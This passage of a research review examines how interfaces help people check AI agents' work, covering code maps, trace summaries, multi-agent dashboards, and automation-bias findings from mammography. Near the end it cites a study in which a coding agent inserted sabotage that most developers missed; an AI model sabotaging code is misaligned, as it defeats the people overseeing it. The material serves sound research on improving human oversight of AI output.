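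In the web shop, the pseudocode might reveal the invoice fault if it read "store the price in cents" for one file and "print the price in euros" for another. If the second read only "print the price", the reviewer would need a reason to ask for more detail. The list of dependencies has the same limitation as the fisheye editor, since it shows the files that the current file uses but not the files that use it. The reviewer starts in the catalogue file, and its list would omit the invoice file, which uses the catalogue.

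### Vibe-GUIDE

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) puts a graph of the project beside the chat window where a developer instructs a coding agent. A language model reads the whole project and divides it into modules by function rather than by folder. Each module appears as a card with a plain-language name. Arrows with labels such as "feeds into" connect the cards, so the developer can see each connection from both ends. The researchers limited the model to eight modules to keep the graph readable.

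In Vibe-GUIDE, clicking on a module shows its features, and clicking on an arrow shows a sentence about how the connection works. Modules blink while the agent is reading or editing their files. When it finishes, the modules it changed stay highlighted until the next request. A "focus mode" draws a more detailed graph of the modules relevant to the current conversation. Vibe-GUIDE is mainly an overview+detail display, with cues for changes and some semantic zooming.

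Sixteen developers took part in the experiment. Eight, chosen at random, worked with the graph, and the other eight had the same interface without it. The developers used an agent to make three successive changes to Python-Markdown, a program that converts simple text into web pages, spending 15 minutes on each. They then took a test about the project while they could still look things up in the interface. The table shows the median for each group.

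| Measure | With graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about features they had built (0 to 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Questions about an unfamiliar feature (0 to 5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Points for relationships between parts (0 to 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Points for exact code locations (0 to 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Mental demand (0 to 6) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Effort (0 to 6) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

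The rows for relationships and locations divide up the points of the whole test, so they overlap with the two rows above them.

On the main measure, a set of questions about features the participants had built, each group earned 44 of 128 possible points. The graph group earned 37 points for relationships and 7 for locations, while the chat group earned 27 and 17. Chou and colleagues argue that knowledge of relationships is harder to replace. A developer can find a forgotten location by searching, but may have to read several files to work out how their contents fit together. Knowing the relationships would also be more useful to someone looking for an error that spans more than one part of a codebase.

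Chou and colleagues compared the groups using Cliff's delta. With eight people in each group, there are 64 ways to pair a graph user with a chat user. Delta is the share of these pairs in which the graph user scored higher minus the share in which the chat user did. For the main measure, delta was 0.03, a lead of two pairs for the graph users, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.53. That interval is compatible with a sizeable advantage for either group, so the similar scores don't show that the two interfaces are equally good. For relationships, delta was 0.45, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.81. The graph probably helped, but chance could still explain the difference.

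In the clearest result, the chat group took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while the graph group worked at about the same pace throughout (delta = −0.80, with an interval that excluded zero). The graph may have helped people build on what they had learned, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and had examined many measures, so it needs another test.

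The graph users' lower trust is hard to interpret because it could reflect either higher sensitivity to errors or only a greater readiness to reject. All 48 task attempts passed their tests, so the experiment had no failures for a sceptical reviewer to catch. The difference in mental demand was also small (delta = 0.14).

People used the graph mostly to look around the codebase, and made 43 of their 47 requests through the chat. On 19 occasions, the graph showed which modules a change had affected. On nine of those, according to the logs, people inspected an affected module or connection before their next request, though two logs have short gaps, so there may have been more. All eight people admitted to accepting some changes without properly checking them. They knew the code had passed the tests, which probably made further checking seem unnecessary.

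In the web shop, the graph would highlight the catalogue after the price change and might show an arrow from there to the invoices, which could prompt the reviewer to ask whether the invoices still work. However, the invoice module would not be highlighted, because the agent hadn't touched it, and some reviewers would take this to mean that it was unaffected. The graph is also limited to eight modules, so in a project with 1,000 functions, each module would represent 125 on average, and an arrow between two of them could stand for dozens of connections. Chou and colleagues haven't tried the system on larger projects, and their method of sending the whole project to the model in one request would not work for very large ones.

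### Rasoi

An ordinary diff shows changed lines, but a reviewer may also want to know how the project's structure has changed. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws a map of a project each time an agent finishes a piece of work and compares it with the previous map. Colours mark the parts and connections that were added, modified or removed, and a summary counts them.

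The maps use the C4 model, an existing method for describing software at four levels. The top level shows the system and the outside services it uses. The levels below show its main applications and databases, the components inside those, and the code. These fixed levels make successive versions easier to compare. The reviewer moves between levels by semantic zooming, while a small map of the whole system stays on the screen. Pointing at a part highlights everything directly connected to it, so someone looking at the catalogue could also see the invoices.

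Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects, including a robotics simulator and an Android app. Sahni and colleagues collected daily comments, interviews and a short survey. Ten of the twelve agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their understanding of the system, but only two agreed that it increased their trust in the agent. Eight said it was most useful at particular moments, usually after the agent had made a large change.

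Three developers found problems with their agents' work. One had asked the agent to make an Android app more robust and noticed from a "−1" in the summary that it had removed something, which turned out to be a sound that warned users. Another had asked the agent to split a web app into modules and became suspicious when the map showed no new parts. This was before the developer ran the code, which turned out to be broken. A third was extending a system for evaluating AI models and found that the agent had not updated the scripts that load and evaluate the models.

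In the last two cases, as with the web shop's fault, the evidence was something that had not changed. A map of the whole project can include unchanged files, which a line-by-line diff does not show. A developer moving an app from one database service to another also used Rasoi to look for parts that still depended on the old one. The map did not show exactly which functions these were, and Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes too general for such specialised questions.

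These cases show that people can use Rasoi to find faults, but not what share of the faults they find, because nobody knows how many the twelve projects contained. There was also no comparison group. The developer who noticed the missing sound might have found it in an ordinary diff, where its code would have appeared as deleted lines.

Rasoi has another weakness as a check on an agent, because it draws its map from the agent's own description of the project. If the agent didn't realise that the invoice module uses the catalogue's prices, it may leave that connection out. The map would then look correct because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused the error in the code. Vibe-GUIDE reduces this risk somewhat by having a separate model describe the project. ExplorViz avoids it by drawing calls that took place while the program ran, though it misses connections that no run has used. For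 a reviewer, the safest map would probably take its connections from the code or from recorded calls, and use a language model only to name and group the parts.

Sahni and colleagues mention an older method, called a reflexion model, in which the reviewer first draws how they expect the system to fit together and a tool then compares the drawing with the structure of the code. The comparison could reveal a missing connection that the agent would never have included. It would not reveal the fault in the web shop, where the connection exists but uses the wrong unit.

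### Understanding a project and finding a fault

None of the controlled experiments on code measured how many planted faults people found in a project. Smith and Cockburn measured how quickly people located things. Jakobsen and Hornbæk also asked how code works or what a change might affect, as did Hansen and colleagues. The tests for CodeZoom and Vibe-GUIDE mainly measured understanding. Several CodeZoom users said the pseudocode helped them find bugs, but the researchers did not test this.

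Understanding a codebase should help a reviewer most in deciding where to look. A reviewer who knows that invoices use the catalogue's prices has a reason to open the invoice module after the unit of those prices changes. They still have to open it, notice that it treats the number as euros, and recognise that this is now wrong. A graph mainly helps the reviewer decide to look, and is much less help in noticing the error.

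The content of the questions matters too. Knowing that a game uses expectimax doesn't help a reviewer see that the agent has implemented it incorrectly. Reviewers also need to know what else a change would break, and Chou and colleagues' questions about relationships come closest to testing this.

Researchers could test reviewing directly by planting faults in code, as they could with map data. A graph might help reviewers find the invoice fault more often but the wrong multiplication less often, because they would have less time to read the code. Vibe-GUIDE's users knew more about relationships and less about exact locations, which hints at such a trade-off.

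### What the comparisons leave open

With eight people in each group, even a large improvement is hard to tell from luck. Suppose six of eight people found a planted fault with the graph and four of eight found it without. If the same ten people would have found the fault with or without the graph, chance would put six or more of them in the graph group about 30% of the time. Researchers would need about 58 people in each group, each looking for one fault, to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in detection from 50% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer people if each person looked for several faults.

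Short tasks leave out the conditions in which these displays should matter most. CodeZoom's participants had an hour for both tools together, including questionnaires. Participants in both Vibe-GUIDE groups pasted the task instructions into the agent, so they could finish without working out how the project fitted together. Chou and colleagues are concerned about "cognitive debt", the gradual loss of understanding that occurs as developers accept code they didn't write. Forty-five minutes of agent-assisted work is too short to measure this loss. Jakobsen and Hornbæk (2012) ran a longer experiment, in which 14 people spent four to six hours with a permanent fisheye view, one that they could call up when needed, and an ordinary editor.

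New tools can also seem better or worse in a short session than in daily use. Students may rate a display generously because it is new, or struggle with controls they would master in a week. Both could have happened with Vibe-GUIDE, whose users had only a short warm-up before the timed tasks.

Comparing a new display with chat alone makes it hard to tell what helped. Vibe-GUIDE gave people a graph, but it also described the project's parts in writing and highlighted what had changed. A plain list of the same information might have worked as well, which would fit Furnas's point that choosing what to show matters more than how it is drawn. CodeZoom likewise gave people explanations that Claude Code's users would have had to request. If the researchers had told the Claude Code group to ask for a summary of each file and read it, the difference in correct answers might have been much smaller.

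Reviewers usually have a diff, a search function and some tests as well as chat. To measure what a map adds to these, an experiment could give one group the usual tools, a second group the same tools plus a text list of everything that depends on the changed code, and a third group the usual tools plus a graph of the same dependencies. If the list and the graph both helped people find the invoice fault, the designer could choose the list, which takes less space and is easier to produce for a project of any size.

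## Experiments on catching errors in agents' work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people whether an agent's answers were right, a task closer to a real review than those in the experiments on code. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser.

### Small errors in a long trace

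In the first study, people used Magentic-UI's ordinary display. One side lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, while the other shows the live browser and screenshots. Each person ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting every appetizer with tuna from a recipe site, and calculating how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the work of both the person and the agent.

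Among the attempts that people completed, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong. The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching.

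In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. This kind of error is hard to find in a trace, because the trace lists what the agent did and gives the reviewer little reason to think about a section the agent never read.

These figures aren't detection rates, because some people noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another found that a list contained only five of six recipes and thought that was good enough. People also disagreed about what counted as correct. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed differed on whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price.

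To measure how well people detect errors, researchers need tasks with a single accepted answer. For the other two studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took such tasks from AssistantBench, a set of questions for testing web agents, and used the agent's own mistakes as the errors to find.

### A flowchart, linked text and a list of requirements

In the second study, people imagined that they were returning to a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was right. They used three summaries of the trace:

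- a flowchart, with a box for each main action and arrows for their order
- linked text, a short explanation of the answer in which underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots
- a list of the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made

For a question about the price of a train ticket on a Friday, for example, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for trains on a Friday. People could also open screenshots from the flowchart and the list, and they could consult the full trace with any of the three summaries. All three summaries were therefore part of an overview+detail display with the same screen layout. The study compared different contents for the overview and did not test overview+detail against zooming or focus+context.

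Each person judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each summary.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 min |
| Linked text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 min |
| Requirements | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 min |

The list of requirements did best, but people also spent about a third longer with it. Extra time could explain some of its advantage.

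The tasks could also explain some of it, because each summary came with different questions. One wrong answer with the list of requirements was that no gyms within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park offered early classes. Anyone who knows that the park is in Manhattan might doubt this without reading the list. One wrong answer with the flowchart was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, which looks plausible to almost everyone.

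The scoring also differed between tasks. People could answer "insufficient information", and during the study Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues realised that this was sometimes reasonable. They counted it as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with linked text, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries. The best and worst summaries differed by six answers out of 23, which could be chance even if the tasks had been identical. The study is therefore better evidence of why people miss errors than of how many they miss.

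### High accuracy with a third of the errors missed

Two-thirds of the answers in this study were wrong. Suppose instead that an agent produces 1,000 outputs and only 5% of them are wrong. If people caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the study, they would get these results:

| Review method | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct outputs rejected (of 950) | Overall accuracy | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
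|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 33 | 0 | 98% | about 2% |
| Flowchart | 20 | 79 | 89% | about 3% |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 5% |

With the list of requirements, reviewers would be correct about 98% of the time but still miss a third of the errors. With the flowchart, they would catch 20 errors that someone who accepted everything without looking would miss, but they would be less accurate than that person. With linked text, they would catch more errors than with the flowchart, but their accuracy would be even lower, at 82%.

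False alarms cause most of these differences because nearly all the outputs are correct. About 8 of the 9 percentage points between the list and the flowchart come from one participant who judged a correct answer to be wrong. The list produced no false alarms in twelve judgements, but that is too few to show that it never does. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, twelve people would still have a 28% chance of making none.

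An overall accuracy figure for a review tool therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of outputs that were wrong. The calculation also assumes that people stay equally alert when errors are rare, which is doubtful.

### Why a plausible process is persuasive

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Others said they became suspicious when the agent did something they wouldn't have done.

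Comparing the agent's steps with one's own is a sensible way to check a plan, and it sometimes helped participants catch errors. One task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant caught the error because no step involved reading the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children. A summary of steps is much less useful for judging how well the agent carried them out. If the agent had included that step but misread the reviews, the process would have looked fine.

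In the web shop, a flowchart might list the steps "find the code that uses prices", "convert it to cents" and "run the tests", which most programmers would also follow. If the agent's search missed the invoice module, the flowchart would still show the first step, and the reviewer would have no reason to doubt it.

The amount of evidence also persuaded some people to accept wrong answers, because they could see screenshots for every criterion they could think of. When several screenshots supported one statement, some people didn't open them all, and many thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

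Taking away the process left some people unable to work out how the pieces fitted together, because the list of requirements was organised by what the answer had to satisfy rather than by the order of events. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the list, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with linked text. One participant said order matters because an early mistake by the agent makes everything after it unreliable, but linked text sometimes presented the steps in reverse.

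People's opinions reflected both problems. On average, they slightly preferred the list of requirements to linked text, and liked the original trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the original trace came first because it had the most detail.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that being cut off from the process might even have helped by making people think harder. This could explain the higher detection rate with the list, but so could the simpler possibility that people checked the full trace more often. An experiment could test this by hiding the full trace from half the participants.

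### Requirements linked to the trace

For the third study, the researchers put the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted both. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. This time, the researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and which tasks were paired with each one.

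They report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. This makes it possible to compare effects on time, accuracy and confidence. For two separate groups of answers, the formula is:

g = J × (M₂ − M₁) / s, with J = 1 − 3 / (4df − 1)

M₁ is the average with the ordinary trace, M₂ the average with the new interface, and s the standard deviation of the two groups combined. The factor J makes the result slightly smaller, because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. In J, df (degrees of freedom) is the number of answers minus two.

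When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 270.8 seconds with the ordinary trace and 229.6 with the new interface. There were 26 such answers, so df is 24 and J is 0.968. The combined standard deviation was 61.7 seconds, which gives g = 0.968 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.65, where the minus sign means that people were faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times are normally distributed, a randomly chosen answer with the new interface would be quicker than one with the ordinary trace about two times in three.

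| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence in a wrong answer they accepted (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

All three intervals are wide. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

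The small rise in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. They rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. With so few wrong answers, a standard test would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the share of errors caught had risen from 54% to nearly 90%.

With the new interface, confidence ratings also no longer separated good decisions from bad ones. With the ordinary trace, people gave an average rating of 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so a low rating was a useful sign that someone else should take a look. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. There were only eleven wrong acceptances with each interface, but a team that sends doubtful cases to a second reviewer should check that a new display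 doesn't remove people's doubts.

Two of the four wrong answers left something out. Asked which Apple board members had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined the board, the agent named one person instead of three. Asked for the highest-rated film that met several conditions, it said no film met them. Participants tended to check things with a clear answer, such as sums or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Several wondered whether the agent had overlooked better sources, but the interface gave them no way to find out. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

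Participants cited a reasonable process to justify wrong decisions less often than in the second study. Some instead cited a reasonable list of requirements, which doesn't prove an answer correct either. One participant accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

The researchers wrote the summaries, requirements and highlights for both studies by hand and followed the trace even when it was wrong, so the interface's green ticks could mislead. An automatic version would probably make extra mistakes, such as leaving out a requirement. But it could check some requirements against the web page instead of the trace, which might catch errors that the handmade lists repeated.

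The agent's answers came from GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, and both models are now old. Newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes, but the rest could be harder to spot. In the third study, many people did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. People would be less likely to do this in everyday use, and they couldn't do it for a job that had taken an agent a whole day.

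### Showing what an agent set aside

Participants in the second study wanted to see more of what the agent hadn't done, such as the options it had rejected and the information it had failed to find. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that shows some of this to researchers returning to an agent's work after hours or days away.

Atlas is an overview+detail display with several kinds of overview. It draws the agent's work as a tree, whose branches show the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, along with its recorded reasons. A second view contains the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings the agent collected or produced. Researchers can arrange these as a list, timeline, table, graph, clusters or two-axis chart, and follow links from any item to the decision behind it.

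Fourteen researchers each reviewed two pieces of agent work on their own research questions. They used Atlas for one and an ordinary chat window with a document viewer for the other. The agent had worked for an average of 84 minutes and left 170 items. The researchers had 20 minutes to review them, or about seven seconds per item.

Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. They rated their workload at a median of 8.8 on a 20-point scale with Atlas and 12.0 without it. The ordinary workspace's transcript contained the same rejected options, but people had trouble finding them. Atlas helped by making a small part of the material easy to see, as Furnas's selections did.

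The benefit was less clear for judging the results. Some participants found the two interfaces about equally useful for deciding whether findings contradicted one another or answered the research question. These judgements span several parts of the work, and people still had to read the documents to make them.

The comparison relies on participants' ratings. An agent's work on someone's own research question doesn't come with a list of known errors, so the ratings can't show whether people would catch more errors with Atlas. The recorded reasons may have the same drawback as the flowchart. If the agent rules out a direction because there is "too little literature", a researcher may find this reasonable and not check whether the agent searched properly.

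### Several agents at once

Checking becomes harder when several agents work at the same time. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, three agents would write at least ten times as much code as one person could read.

Several recent designs try to help by showing each agent's status. *AgentGUI* (2026) draws agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office, and each desk has a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline and more technical views. In *OrchVis*, Zhou (2025) proposes a layered display of agents' goals and the conflicts between them, and considers human oversight of several agents underexplored. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers, who had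 trouble finding errors in long conversations between agents.

*Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems* (Kitano et al., 2026) describes a dashboard for people who oversee research agents that coordinate with one another. According to Long and colleagues, people in the project used three agents at once for six weeks and found the amount of information overwhelming. Kitano's team responded by sorting the agents' traces into categories. The project is a useful example of the problem, but it doesn't show whether sorting helped anyone notice a mistake.

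ParallelPilot has been through a more controlled test. It has three parts, which developers use alongside their usual coding tools:

- A planning view shows which tasks depend on one another and which would change the same file, and suggests what each agent should do and in what order.
- A logger keeps a full record of each agent's session, a medium-length account and a brief summary.
- A dashboard has a card for each task, which is blue while the agent is working, green when it reports that it has finished, and blinking yellow when it needs attention.

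The dashboard and the agents' own windows form an overview+detail display. Moving from a brief summary to the longer account and then to the full record is similar to semantic zooming.

Sixteen developers used ParallelPilot for one small project and only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for another. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit. The researchers varied the order and which tool went with which project.

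| Measure | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot and were much more aware of when an agent needed them. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. When the researchers asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

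The experiment didn't measure whether people verified the output correctly. Participants didn't have to review the code, and the researchers checked only lightly that each completed task matched a real change. With ParallelPilot, people averaged less than two and a half minutes per completed task, which left little time for careful reading. Some of the extra tasks could contain faults that nobody looked for.

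Interviews suggest that the dashboard could make some faults harder to notice. One participant said they tended to keep moving forward and were less likely to inspect the work closely. Two others said that switching between agents' windows had helped them remember what each agent was doing. This tedious switching seems to have given them some of the awareness that Hornbæk and Hertzum distinguish from an on-screen overview. Because the dashboard tracked the agents for them, they had less reason to build their own picture of the project.

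It is also unclear which part of ParallelPilot made people faster. They watched a five-minute introduction to managing several agents before using it, and the planning view did work that Copilot users had to do or request themselves. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they later used Copilot alone, which probably narrowed the difference between the two setups.

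Several agents can also create cross-part errors that no single agent would make. In the web shop, one agent might convert the catalogue to cents while another adds a discount to the invoices, still in euros. Each change could be correct on its own. ParallelPilot's planning view might warn the developer that the second task depends on the first, but if its language model doesn't detect the connection, the developer gets no warning and both cards turn green.

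### An experiment that would compare the layouts

A preliminary search found no experiment that compared how well people catch known errors in AI output using overview+detail, zooming and focus+context interfaces, although one may exist. Long and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Researchers could use a similar method to compare layouts, by planting faults in an agent's work and counting how many people notice them with each layout.

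The material should be too long for anyone to read in the time available. The students in Copenhagen read scientific papers at roughly four minutes per page. At that pace, a reviewer with an hour could read about a quarter of a 60-page generated report and would have to choose which quarter. The researchers could use several reports of this length and several coding projects of comparable difficulty.

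Some faults should be local, such as a figure that differs from its source. Others should involve several parts, such as two sections that give different figures for the same savings, or a module that the agent should have changed but didn't. Faults from real agents would be more realistic than invented ones, but experts would have to find them first. Some of the material should have no known faults, so that the researchers can measure false alarms.

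Every layout should contain the same headings, summaries and links, and any highlights or warnings should also be the same. Overview+detail would keep the summaries beside the full text or code. Zooming would fill the screen with the summaries until the reviewer opened a part. Focus+context would expand a part in place and keep the others short. Each layout should also let the reviewer keep the same number of parts open, or the result would be as ambiguous as the one from Schaffer's telephone network experiment.

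Each reviewer would use all three layouts with different material, and the researchers would vary the order of the layouts and which material goes with each. Suppose a reviewer faces eight cross-part faults with each layout, and one layout raises detection from 50% to 65%. About 30 reviewers would give an 80% chance of confirming the difference, after allowing for three comparisons between layouts. This assumes that the layout helps everyone equally and that finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding another. If either assumption is wrong, the experiment would probably need more reviewers.

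The software should also record which parts were on the screen and for how long, to separate faults that reviewers never reached from those they looked at without noticing. A layout could help with the first kind by leading reviewers to the right place, and with the second by making parts easier to compare.

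## Experiments on highlights, labels and AI-written critiques

In any layout, cues such as highlights and warnings influence how reviewers divide their limited time. Suppose an agent has written 1,000 functions, 50 of them faulty, and a reviewer has an hour to check them, an average of 3.6 seconds each. A tool highlights 100 functions, including 40 of the faulty ones. If the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each highlighted function, ten minutes remain for the other 900, or two-thirds of a second each. The reviewer will probably catch more of the 40 highlighted faults and fewer of the other ten.

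Highlights also change what the reviewer expects to find. Across the whole project, one function in 20 is faulty, but two in five of the highlighted functions are faulty and only one in 90 of the rest. A reviewer who has learned this has good reason to look less carefully at unhighlighted code, which makes the faults there easier to miss. Much of the evidence for both effects comes from people searching medical and military images.

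### Cancers that the software missed

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that may show cancer. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested how the software's errors affect people's decisions. Twenty people who read mammograms for UK screening centres judged 60 cases, half of them with cancer, and decided which patients to recall for further tests. The researchers chose the cases so that the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It put no marks on nine of these and marked only the wrong places on the other eleven. Later, 19 other readers judged the same cases without the software.

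| Cases | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

For the unmarked cases, the signal detection formulas give a c of about 0.6 without the software and 1.2 with it when the readers are pooled, so readers were much more reluctant to recall a patient when the software showed them no marks. They also seem to have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, since d′ was about 1.1 without the software and 0.7 with it.

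The two groups may have differed in skill. Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after the first had done surprisingly badly, so they couldn't assign readers at random. The readers with the software did nine percentage points worse even on correctly marked cancers, although this could be chance. If that gap reflects weaker readers, subtracting it leaves 16 of the 25 points for unmarked cancers but only 4 of the 13 for cancers marked in the wrong place. However, radiologists, the most highly qualified readers, made up 12 of the 20 readers with the software and only 6 of the 19 without it. The evidence that missing marks mislead people is therefore fairly good, but it is weaker for misplaced marks.

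Some of the cancers were probably impossible to see. Six experienced readers examined all 30 with the locations shown, and the researchers excluded six cancers as a check, based on these readers' comments. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers when using the software and 54% without it.

Everyone who used the software had already used it in a larger trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers. This set contained nine, and some readers didn't notice the change. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

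Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something suspicious and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. A mini-map that shades unread code could discourage reviewers from stopping early, but it wouldn't stop them from taking the lack of a highlight as evidence that the code is fine.

### Later tests and possible remedies

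In the larger trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the software, which had no significant effect on their average performance. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a later analysis found that this average hid a mixture of benefits and harms, which depended on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) addresses the problem of separating decisions that the software improves from those it makes worse.

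Later experiments support the main finding. *The message matters*, published in 2024, summarises several of them. People missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but when it failed to mark a cancer, they missed it more often than they would have without any aid. Incorrect marks also increased false alarms.

An aid that raises detection may still not help people tell good from bad. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists judged 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later developed cancer. With the software, they identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2% without it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. By the same formulas, d′ was about 0.5 with and without the software, while c fell from 0.7 to 0.45. The software seems to have made the radiologists readier to recall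 patients but no better at telling the cases apart, perhaps because it had also marked 82% of the cases without cancer.

Warnings can make people rely less on the absence of a mark, but mild ones may not be enough. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that simply telling people about the software's benefits or drawbacks had no effect. A stronger warning, with instructions about the software's failures, reduced overreliance, and a third experiment with rarer cancers had a similar result.

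Delaying the marks can also help. When people had to search an image before seeing the software's marks, they missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. When they could choose whether to turn the software on, they did so in only 34% of trials. A code reviewer could likewise read a short diff before switching on the highlights. But this wouldn't suit a project of 1,000 functions, where reviewers need highlights because they don't have time to search everything first.

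### Targets that nobody expected

Cues can also draw attention away from things they weren't meant to mark. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were correct either 100% or 75% of the time. In a closely related experiment, a nuclear device sometimes appeared in the scene, and participants knew that reporting it was their top priority. Cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from the device.

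Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports that people found unexpected targets more often when the cues were only partly reliable. This suggests that people search more widely when they know a cue can fail. More recent experiments with headset displays partly support these findings. Cues made searches more efficient and people followed wrong cues, but the tendency to miss an uncued high-priority target was only a trend.

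It probably matters whether a cue marks too much or misses targets. The mammogram readers knew that their software was often wrong, but nearly all the mistakes they had seen were unnecessary marks. Such mistakes teach people to distrust marks, but only missed targets give them a reason to search unmarked areas. A highlighter that marks far too much code could therefore make its users distrust highlights and still leave them too confident about the code it doesn't highlight.

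In the web shop, a tool that highlights doubtful arithmetic could mark the multiplication error. The reviewer would correct it and might reasonably think the review had succeeded, although nothing in the invoice module would have triggered a highlight.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for objects such as tools in cluttered pictures. They missed a larger share of the targets when fewer pictures contained one. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the displays contain one.

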